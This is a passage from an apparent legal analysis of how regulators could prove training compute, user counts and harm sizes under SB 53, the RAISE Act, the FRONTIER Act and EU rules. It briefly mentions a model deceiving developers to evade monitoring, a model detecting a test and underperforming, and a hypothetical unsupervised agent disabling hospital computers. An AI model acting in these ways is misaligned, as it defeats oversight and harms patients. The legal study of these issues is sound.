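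Knowledge would matter much more for people further from the order. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, regardless of compute. The order binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who has actual notice of it and acts in concert with the developer. An engineer at an affiliate might know about the order but not that a colleague had filled a training dataset with the suspended model's answers. Under *Staples*, prosecutors should have to prove that the engineer knew where the data came from.

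Some orders would permit use of a model under certain conditions, such as a specified safeguard. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) is the closest case for a developer that thought it had met those conditions. Federal law lets doctors prescribe controlled drugs within their authorization. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. An honest mistake can be a defense even if it was unreasonable, though a jury is less likely to believe that a very unreasonable mistake was honest. If a developer wrongly concluded that its new filter met the order's requirements, the same reasoning would protect it from conviction but not from the civil penalty, which doesn't require willfulness.

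Courts may be less demanding about facts that only measure the harm. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), a former bank employee had logged into the bank's computer. The Ninth Circuit held that the government didn't have to prove she meant to damage the bank's files, because the hacking law's intent requirement covered only the unauthorized access.

An emergency order would have to identify the model and describe the source of the danger, but the bill doesn't require a compute estimate. If the order included one, the developer could dispute the figure at the hearing while its engineers still had the logs, and an executive who had read it would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known why the model was covered.

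## How can training compute be proved?

Even the developer has to calculate a model's training compute, because no meter in a data center records it. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, described two methods in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure of 10^26. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define which work counts toward 10^26 but don't prescribe a way to calculate it, so expert witnesses in an American case would probably use much the same arithmetic as the Commission.

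### Two ways to calculate it

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilization, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Take 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35 percent utilization:

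20,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25

That total is well over the EU threshold and about half the American threshold of 10^26 operations. At full speed the same chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the run passed the American threshold only if utilization was above roughly 64 percent. A rental invoice shows how many chips a developer had and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, but utilization usually appears only in the developer's own monitoring data. When the Commission illustrated the method on a small image model, it used the 200,000 chip-hours that the maker had published and assumed 50 percent utilization.

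Peak speed also depends on how the developer stores numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and the American definitions don't distinguish between precisions either. If the developer in this example had used 8-bit numbers throughout, the same chips running for 90 days at the same utilization would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations and crossed the American threshold.

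The architecture-based method starts from the model's design and its data. For many large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26.

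The formula works only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used an eighth of its parameters at a time, the figure would fall to about 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator who knew the parameter count from a leak but not the design could be wrong by a factor of eight.

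*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests checking a developer's declared figure by comparing two estimates, one based on the chips used and the other on the model's design. If the chip-based estimate is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the design-based estimate is 0.9 × 10^26, the difference could come from later training, abandoned runs or an overestimate of utilization, and an investigator would know which records to ask for next.

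The guidelines let a provider choose any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. This margin is sensible for a company that must notify officials before training ends, but it is too wide to settle a close case. A developer could report 0.9 × 10^26 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^26.

### Which operations count

The two sides may also agree on which operations were run but disagree about which ones count toward the total. Under the guidelines, a provider should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the provider used a model to write private training data, it must also count the compute spent on samples it discarded. For example, if it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, all 100 count. Compute used to generate publicly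 accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

The guidelines exclude testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They also exclude the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains another, usually smaller model to imitate it.

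The table applies these rules to an invented developer whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a project, not including the parent model.

| Work | Operations | Counts under the EU guidelines? | Counts under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
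| Abandoned experiments | 1 × 10^25 | No | Not mentioned |
| Testing | 0.5 × 10^25 | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model | 3 × 10^26 | No | Not mentioned |

A regulator working from the chip bill would count 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer, counting only the work that the American texts list, would count 0.9 × 10^26. Both figures would be factually correct, so the dispute would be about law. Synthetic data would probably be the main issue, since adding it to the developer's count brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is over 10^26. The regulator could argue that preparing data is part of the computing "for" a training run. The developer could answer that the AI Act's preamble names synthetic data, and that California's legislature, writing a year later, left it out.

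Distillation could make a bigger difference. Lawfare warns that developers could avoid SB 53 by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one with similar abilities, unless California counts the larger model's compute too. It acknowledges that this would be hard to trace when anyone can download the larger model. New York's attorney general would face the same question. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expressly cover models trained on a suspended model's outputs, which suggests that the Act's drafters considered distillation and chose to leave it out of the compute definition.

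The American definitions add up successive rounds of training. If a developer trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and later updates it twice, using 0.15 × 10^26 each time, the second update takes it past 10^26. The developer may then need records from a run it finished a year or more earlier.

### How precise the evidence has to be

Errors in compute estimates usually multiply. An outsider who guesses the wrong utilization and the wrong number of chips is off by some factor, not by a fixed number of operations. Assume that an outsider's best estimate is 1.2 × 10^26 and that one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.5. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 0.8 and 1.8 × 10^26. The chance that it is above 10^26 is:

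Φ(ln 1.2 / ln 1.5) = Φ(0.45) ≈ 67 percent

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of uncertainty. Its last column uses the rough percentages that scholars attach to the three standards.

| Uncertainty in an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 | Chance that the run passed 10^26 | Standards it would meet |
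|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 60% | Preponderance |
| Factor of 1.5 | 67% | Preponderance |
| Factor of 1.3 | 76% | Preponderance, perhaps clear and convincing |
| Factor of 1.1 | 97% | All three |
| Factor of 1.05 | Over 99.9% | All three |

A developer with good logs knows how many tokens it processed and how large the model was, so its own calculation is plausibly accurate to within a factor of 1.05. With that evidence, the same estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would satisfy a criminal jury.

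The choice of standard matters much less once the logs are available. With an uncertainty factor of 1.5, any best estimate between 1.00 and about 1.95 × 10^26 would be enough for a preponderance but not for proof beyond reasonable doubt. With a factor of 1.05, that range shrinks to between 1.00 and about 1.08 × 10^26.

Suppose 100 developers went to trial and the only evidence against each was an outside estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Under a preponderance standard, the regulator would win every case, and about 33 of the findings would be wrong. Under a reasonable doubt standard, it would lose every case, including about 67 against developers that had crossed the threshold. The logs would correct nearly all of these mistakes under either standard. A legislature worried about wrongful penalties would therefore protect innocent developers better by making sure the logs exist than by raising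 the standard of proof.

These figures depend on outside estimates being as likely to be too low as too high. If outside estimates run 30 percent too high on average, the estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 should be 0.92 × 10^26. The chance of being over the threshold then drops to about 42 percent, and the regulator would lose even under the preponderance standard.

### How good outside estimates are

There is some evidence that public estimates of training compute run high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that public estimates had typically been too high. The operation count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the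 forum LessWrong.

In the same discussion, the analyst Vladimir Nesov explained how one such estimate went wrong. Nesov had put the initial training of Claude Opus 4.x, a group of Anthropic models, at 3 × 10^26 operations, the work of about 50,000 H100 chips using 8-bit numbers. Nesov inferred this partly from the price of using the models, since larger models cost more to run. After Kaplan's article, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used the equivalent of 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers. Half the chips, each doing half as many operations per second, would mean about a quarter of the original figure, so the estimate fell from three times the threshold to somewhat below it. Both figures are guesses, but the revision shows a careful outsider can be wrong by much more than a factor of 1.5.

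Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much compute models take to train, gives 80 percent confidence intervals for its forecasts of how many models will pass a given threshold. The intervals allow for uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and the way developers divide compute among models. Even a very accurate forecast that 40 models will pass 10^26 doesn't prove that the defendant trained one of them, so a court would need to know how far off an estimate for one particular model might be.

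Outsiders often have little information about how much compute a developer used. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of new reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They based much of their own guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

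In federal court, a judge might exclude an outside estimate of training compute before the jury hears it. Judges must exclude expert testimony unless the side offering it shows that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, and one thing they consider is the method's known error rate. To give that rate, an expert would need to have compared earlier estimates, perhaps for ten models, with the developers' logs.

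Kaplan's article refers to "most" models without naming them, so it can't establish that any particular model was below the threshold. Under hearsay rules, the government could quote the article against Anthropic, but Anthropic generally couldn't offer its own article to prove that the statement was true. Anthropic would have to call a witness and, most likely, produce the logs.

The same caution applies to claims about how many models the state laws cover. Shortly after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts who thought that only a few models exceeded the law's compute threshold. If their estimates were too high, the true number was even smaller.

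### Getting the records

A regulator's easiest source is the developer's own report. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a provider in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold and must document how it estimated its compute. Under the guidelines, this record should include the provider's assumptions and uncertainties. If the provider gave a different figure in a later dispute, it would have trouble explaining the change.

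The FRONTIER Act would require much less. A large developer would have to register, but would give only its names, addresses, owners and contacts. Its transparency report for each model would have to include the release date, languages and risk assessments, but not the training compute. Registration would still be useful evidence, because a company that registers as a large developer more or less admits that it trained a model above 10^26 operations.

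Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a large developer would have to let an outside auditor see all the records reasonably necessary for an annual audit. But the audit would cover whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so the auditor might have no reason to check the compute. The developer could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. It would have to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years, but the bill's audit provisions don't require it to keep the training logs. The Attorney General could see only a redacted version of the report.

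Redactions can remove most of the evidence a court would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an assessment for which the nonprofit had unusually broad access to the company. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. That may be fair for a voluntary assessment, but a jury can't weigh redacted evidence. In a lawsuit, the government would need the records themselves, probably under a court order that kept them confidential.

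A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, and the government needs far less evidence to get one than to win a case. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to investigate on suspicion alone, or just to make sure that a company is obeying the law. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas from federal wage officials, arguing that the wage law didn't cover them. The Court enforced the subpoenas because finding out whom the law covered was part of the investigation. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't refuse a subpoena by insisting that its model fell below 10^26 operations. A company also can't rely on the privilege against self-incrimination, which doesn't protect corporations.

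Those cases help only if a statute lets officials issue subpoenas. California's attorney general has that power under general state law. The FRONTIER Act's section on transparency and reporting doesn't provide it, so the Justice Department might have to sue first and then demand the logs through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. An outside estimate that puts the chance at 67 percent should be enough to support the complaint, which only has to make a plausible case.

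Cloud companies are another source of evidence. Erben and colleagues point out that a company that rents out chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A regulator could subpoena the provider if the developer's own logs were missing or looked doctored. Cloud records wouldn't help with a developer that owns its data centers.

A regulator might not know that a training run had taken place. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared training runs as a separate problem, and suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Engineers who worked on a run are the most likely to know about it, but many change jobs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel advising California's governor has recommended extending the state's whistleblower protections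 to contractors and former employees. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. To report that figure, a company would need to track what its chips were doing, which would make it easier to separate training from other uses.

### When the logs are gone

A developer whose logs put it below the threshold has a strong reason to produce them, so a jury may become suspicious if it doesn't. But under the federal rules, a court can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the company deleted them intending to keep them from the other side. If the company was merely careless, the court can take milder steps to repair the harm. The rule covers only records that the company should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. A developer that automatically erased its logs after 90 days, long before anyone questioned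 its compute, would probably face no penalty.

California's Evidence Code is somewhat more helpful to the state. Jurors can consider a party's willful suppression of evidence, and should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. A developer that still had its logs but offered only an expert's rough estimate would risk losing on that ground alone.

Wage law has a stronger remedy for missing records. Federal law requires employers to record how long people work. The Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946) that when an employer fails to do so, workers who prove that they did unpaid work need only enough evidence for a reasonable inference about how much. The employer must then produce precise figures or rebut the inference, and if it can't, the court may award an approximate sum. The Supreme Court thought it unfair for an employer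 to benefit from its own failure to keep records.

An AI law could work the same way if it first required developers to keep compute logs. The comparison is closest for the number of days a violation lasted. It is weaker for the 10^26 threshold, because the workers in *Mt. Clemens* still had to prove in the ordinary way that their employer owed them something, and a developer below the threshold owes no duty at all. A legislature could address this by adding a rebuttable presumption that a developer crossed the threshold if it failed to keep the required logs.

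### A poor proxy that is easy to prove

Lawmakers chose compute because it is supposed to indicate how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but considers it the best available for now. Erben and colleagues agree that nothing else scores as well, since compute is measurable before a model's release and outsiders can check it. But they say the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning after training, while answering questions.

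According to Kaplan's figures, some of the models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier of what AI can do. The company could have released them without triggering any duty that applies only to models above the threshold. Better training methods will probably make this more common. Nesov supposes that recent methods cut the compute a model needs to about a third, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take about 10^26. Officials would consider such advances when they review the FRONTIER Act's threshold every two years, but only Congress could lower it.

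To enforce the law, the government would have to prove that a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not that the model was dangerous. A developer couldn't escape an American compute threshold by showing that its model was harmless. If compute is a bad proxy for danger, the law will cover the wrong models, but the amount of compute will be no harder to prove. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. A low standard of proof is more appropriate for a filter than for a threshold that also exposes developers to daily fines.

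Measures that track ability more closely may be harder to prove. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers share their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI calculates it on its own test data, so two companies' figures would be comparable only if both used the same text and neither had trained on it. Perplexity also misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had better perplexity than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

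A threshold based on the capability score would have put the two models in the right order. But the government would then have to prove that score in court, and experts could disagree about which tests to include, how many attempts the model should get and whether it had detected the test and lowered its performance.

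## How can the number of users or the size of a harm be proved?

People can count users and deaths directly, unlike arithmetic operations. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a user and which deaths or losses to attribute to a model.

### Accounts, visitors and people exposed

A hypothetical photo-editing website has an AI image generator. In one month, 700,000 people log in, 1.8 million devices load the generator's page, 400,000 people type a prompt, and 5 million people see one of its images elsewhere online. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies above 1 million monthly visitors or users. The site is under that threshold by the number of people who logged in or typed a prompt, but far over it by the number who saw an image.

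The word "visitors" probably covers people who open the page and leave without making an image, since it would otherwise add little to "users". It probably doesn't cover people who see the images elsewhere. That makes the 1.8 million devices the best starting point, but this figure may include automated programs and count some people more than once. If a tenth of the devices are automated programs, 1.62 million remain. If the average person visits on 1.6 devices, the site has about 1.01 million visitors and the law applies. At 1.7 devices per person, it has about 950,000 and the law doesn't apply.

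An expert could estimate the number of devices per person from account holders, because they log in on each device. But account holders may use the site on more devices than casual visitors do, which would make the estimate of the audience too low. The Act also doesn't specify whether "monthly" means any single month or an average. A site that had 1.4 million visitors in May, after one feature went viral, might average only 800,000 over the year.

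### Zalando's 83 million users

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly "active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In April 2023 the European Commission decided that Zalando, a fashion retailer, had more than 83 million. Zalando challenged the decision and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains the ruling.

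Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site. The court held that only the second business makes it an online platform, so only people who saw information from those outside sellers counted. Seeing a product's name, description or photograph was enough, even without a purchase. Zalando estimated the number at around 30 million, based on the value of the outside sellers' sales.

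When Zalando and an outside company sold the same product, they shared one page with the same text and pictures, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or another detail. Zalando therefore couldn't identify which of its 83 million users had seen outside sellers' information. Because of this, the court let the Commission treat all of them as having seen it.

The outcome depended mostly on the definition of a recipient. The law counts people who saw outside sellers' information, whereas sales figures show only what people bought. A shopper who looks at ten jackets from outside sellers and then buys Zalando's own shoes is therefore a recipient. The Commission's total also left a wide margin, since Zalando would have been over the threshold if about 54 percent of its 83 million users had seen an outside seller's information. That seems likely on a site with shared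 product pages. The court didn't need to rely on this estimate, because it made Zalando bear the consequences of being unable to separate its data.

An American court would probably be more cautious. Under SB 942 the state would have to prove the number of visitors. A jury could infer from the site's design that most of them had seen the generator, but a judge would be unlikely to tell jurors to count everyone unless a statute provided for it. The difference would matter for a search engine that puts AI answers on some of its results pages and keeps no record of who saw them, because everyone who searched would count under the reasoning in *Zalando*.

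A Zalando spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the company would appeal, and complained that enforcement was uneven because there was no common method for counting users. The complaint is partly justified, since two companies with identical audiences could have different duties because one kept better records. However, a company that expects to be near the threshold can start recording what each visitor sees.

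User numbers are much easier to prove when the law requires companies to publish them. According to the EU General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon announced in February 2023, as the Digital Services Act required, that its European store had more than 45 million average monthly recipients. The Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later. Amazon then unsuccessfully challenged the 45 million threshold itself. California could make user numbers easier to prove by requiring AI providers to publish their monthly figures.

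### When each call is a violation

Dish Network, a satellite television company, sold subscriptions partly through retailers that called people who had asked not to be called. The federal government and four states sued it in 2009. After a five-week trial without a jury, a judge in Illinois found more than 65 million violations and ordered the company to pay $280 million.

On appeal, Dish argued that it had made one continuing mistake by failing to coordinate the retailers' do-not-call lists. Federal law counts a continuing failure as one violation per day. Judge Easterbrook (2020), in *United States of America v. Dish Network L.L.C.*, rejected the argument because the telemarketing rule forbids the call itself. A company that fails to coordinate the lists breaks no rule if it never calls the people on them.

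A continuing failure that lasted five years would have carried a maximum penalty of about $18 million, at $10,000 a day. Counting 66 million calls at $10,000 each gave a maximum of $660 billion. Easterbrook wrote that an award of that size would be impossible to justify, but he saw nothing wrong with the maximum, since it was so high only because Dish had broken the law so many times.

Miscounting by a million calls would have changed the maximum penalty by $10 billion, but it would have changed the actual award much less, since $280 million came to about $4 a call. The appeals court still sent the amount back to the trial judge, who had set it at 20 percent of a year's profits. Easterbrook told her to start from the harm the calls caused and then add a multiplier, because many violations go undetected. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced that Dish had agreed to pay $210 million,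 which is about $3 a call.

Under this approach, the number of users multiplies an AI penalty only if the law forbids something the company does to each user. A developer that publishes no safety framework has left out one document, however many users it has. SB 942's duty to embed origin information in AI-made images is closer to the telephone rule. The state could argue that every unlabeled image is a violation, so 100,000 images at $5,000 each would bring a $500 million penalty. The Act counts each day as a separate violation, so the legislature may have meant to penalize days rather than images. But Dish relied on a similar clause and lost, so a provider couldn't count on that reading.

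### Three questions about a harm

Another part of the *Dish Network* opinion is useful for proving what an AI model did. The trial judge had held that Dish caused the illegal calls simply by hiring the retailers. Easterbrook was skeptical and thought the central question should be "cause what?", because hiring a retailer causes calls but not necessarily unlawful ones.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. This definition raises three questions that need different evidence: whether anyone was harmed, how many people were harmed, and whether the model contributed to the harm in a way that mattered.

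Imagine that an AI agent, working without supervision, disables the computers of a group of hospitals for two weeks. During that time 130 patients die, compared with an average of 70 in the same two weeks of earlier years. Medical records might show that a few patients died because doctors couldn't see their test results, which would prove that harm occurred. They probably wouldn't show how many of the 130 would have died anyway.

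Statistics could show whether the outage caused more than 50 deaths. Deaths would normally average 70 and vary by about 8 either way. The outage caused more than 50 deaths if fewer than 80 patients would have died without it, and the chance of that is about 87 percent. The state could therefore prove this by a preponderance of the evidence without identifying all the victims. If the developer's expert showed that the normal figure was 75 deaths, the chance would fall to about 70 percent. Serious injuries count toward the same total, so they might be enough to prove the state's case.

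Investigators would need computer forensics to establish what the model contributed. The agent may have found and exploited the weakness in the hospitals' network, or a human hacker may have done that and used the model only to write the ransom note. In the second case, the model contributed to the extortion but probably not to the deaths. The model doesn't have to be the only cause, so a developer couldn't escape responsibility by showing that the hospitals had also failed to keep paper records.

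SB 53's alternative threshold is $1 billion in property damage or loss, and the property can be intangible. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, but it is unclear from the text whether lost sales do. The losses must also come from a single incident. If a self-spreading program cost 40 companies $30 million each, the $1.2 billion total would meet the threshold if a court treated the losses as one incident, but not if it treated each company's loss separately.

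A court deciding whether losses passed $1 billion can rely on a much rougher estimate than a judge needs when calculating a fraud loss at sentencing. If experts' estimates ranged from $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion, for example, they would all agree that the losses passed the threshold.

### The definitions compared

New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act use the same figures for deaths, injuries and property damage as SB 53, but they differ in some details that affect what the government would have to prove. The New York column follows the amendment as introduced, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27 and that this version aligned some key definitions with California's.

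| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm, from one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Same | Help that is not publicly available, with those weapons or cyber weapons |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Always reportable |
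| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Always reportable |
| Deadline for most reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident happened | Same as New York |

Under SB 53, a lawsuit about help with a biological weapon would need experts to judge whether the model's help was as good as a specialist's. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would instead require evidence that the help wasn't publicly available, which means proving that nobody had published it. The state laws also exclude information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, but they list this as an exception, so a court might expect the developer to prove that it applies.

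The difference over stolen weights is larger. Under the federal bill, the government would only have to show that someone gained access without permission. Under the California Legislature's wording, it would also have to show that the theft led to a death or injury. Stolen weights can pass between many people, so tracing a particular death or injury back to one theft could be nearly impossible.

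In most cases under SB 53, the state wouldn't have to prove any harm. The size of a harm or risk would matter mainly in cases about unreported incidents and misleading statements, and in disputes over the federal bill's emergency orders.

### Proving that a risk existed

A developer could also violate SB 53 without anyone being harmed. The law requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. To win a case about a missing report, the state would have to prove the increase in risk.

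Under a preponderance standard, the state has to show that a material risk more likely than not existed, but not that a disaster was more likely than not. Suppose a jury is sure that a model had a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The attack would probably never happen, but that is no defense. The jurors would only have to decide whether a 1 percent chance is "material", a word the statutes don't define.

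Usually the jurors would be unsure of the figure as well. They might think it 60 percent likely that a safety test was sound and the chance of disaster was 1 percent, and 40 percent likely that the test was flawed and the chance was close to zero. If a 1 percent chance is material, the state would win. If the jurors instead thought it only 40 percent likely that the test was sound, the state would lose, even though the overall chance of disaster would fall only from 0.6 percent to 0.4 percent.

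The state could reply that a 0.4 percent chance of 10,000 deaths, or 40 expected deaths, is a material risk in itself, so the jurors wouldn't need to decide whether the test was sound. That reply depends on treating a risk as a judgment that already includes the uncertainty, rather than as a fact about the world that someone must first establish. American courts have leaned both ways on this question.

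The leading case for treating the size of a harm as a fact is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, based mostly on evidence from workers with much heavier exposure. In one study of 748 workers, seven had died of leukemia, compared with an expected 1.4, but the air in their plants had at times contained hundreds of parts per million. OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise.

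The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk. He left the agency to decide what counted as significant, but said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might well. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life that comes to about one in 2,000, so even the industry's figure was much closer to the gasoline example.

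Stevens allowed OSHA to rely on cautious assumptions, without scientific certainty, as long as reputable scientists supported them. OSHA could also require monitoring and medical tests below the limit to check whether it had set the limit too high. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, so it is weaker authority than a majority ruling. Justice Marshall, writing for four dissenters, objected that Stevens's opinion made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

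Four years earlier, a federal appeals court had been more willing to let an agency act on uncertain evidence. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. Manufacturers argued that the EPA first had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. The D.C. Circuit upheld the restrictions by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976). Judge Wright wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can be enough.

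Lead also raised a problem of contribution much like the one in AI law. People absorb lead from food, old paint and the air, and once it is in the blood nobody can tell where it came from. The court let the EPA consider what gasoline added to the total. A person planning an attack might use a model, a textbook and a search engine, and no expert could say exactly how much each had helped. "Materially contribute" could allow a similar approach, except that publicly available information is excluded.

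In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit held that assessing a danger is partly a matter of policy, for which an agency must give good reasons but doesn't need the kind of findings a trial produces. That reasoning suits an agency writing a rule for the future better than it suits a penalty suit, where a jury would decide whether one company broke the law and an agency's policy judgment would not replace the jury's verdict. The benzene test therefore seems the better guide for penalties, while *Ethyl* would help the government more in defending an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act explicitly makes probability and magnitude factors in its definition of acceptable levels of risk mitigation, which licensed auditors would have to assess, but not in its definition of catastrophic risk.

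### When every fact is probable but the whole case isn't

The conjunction problem gets worse with each fact that a party has to prove. In a lawsuit over the hospital attack, the state would have to prove at least three things. The model must have passed 10^26 operations, it must have materially contributed to the harm, and the harm must have reached more than 50 people. Suppose the jurors are 70 percent sure of each, and the three facts are independent. The chance that all three are true is:

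0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 percent

The state would still win. If 100 such cases went to trial, about 66 developers would lose when they should have won.

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that if proof follows the ordinary rules of probability, courts are wrong to treat proof of each element as proof of the whole claim. Courts could instead require the whole claim to be more than 50 percent likely, but then each element would become harder to prove as the number of elements grew. A plaintiff would have to prove each of three independent elements to about 79 percent, and each of nine to about 93 percent. Under that rule, a legislature could make a law harder to enforce just by splitting one condition into two.

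Cohen concluded that courts don't measure proof by ordinary probability. He proposed a scale on which a set of facts is as well supported as its weakest member. This matches how judges talk, and it means that three well-supported facts make a well-supported case. But it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. If the 70 percent figures are accurate, the state still wins 66 cases it should lose.

One reply is that the elements of a real case are rarely independent. If three facts are each 70 percent likely, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent, depending on how they are connected. The computer logs that show the agent attacked the hospitals would also show how many it reached, so a juror who accepts the model's contribution should become more confident about the number of victims. If that raised the likelihood of the third fact from 70 to 90 percent, the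 likelihood of the whole case would rise from 34 to 44 percent, which is still less than half.

In "Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof" (2013), the law professor Edward Cheng argues that jurors should compare the plaintiff's account with each alternative separately, instead of with all of them combined. In the independent example, the state's account has a probability of 34 percent. That is more than twice the probability of any of the best alternatives, in which exactly one of the three facts is false and which have a probability of about 15 percent each. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reach a similar result without numbers in "Relative Plausibility and Its Critics" (2019), where they argue that jurors choose the better of the competing explanations for the evidence as a whole.

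These are good descriptions of how trials work, and they explain why a developer can't win just by listing doubts, but they are less convincing as a justification. A developer owes nothing if any one of the three facts is false, and there is a 66 percent chance that at least one is. It shouldn't matter that this chance is spread across several ways the developer could be innocent.

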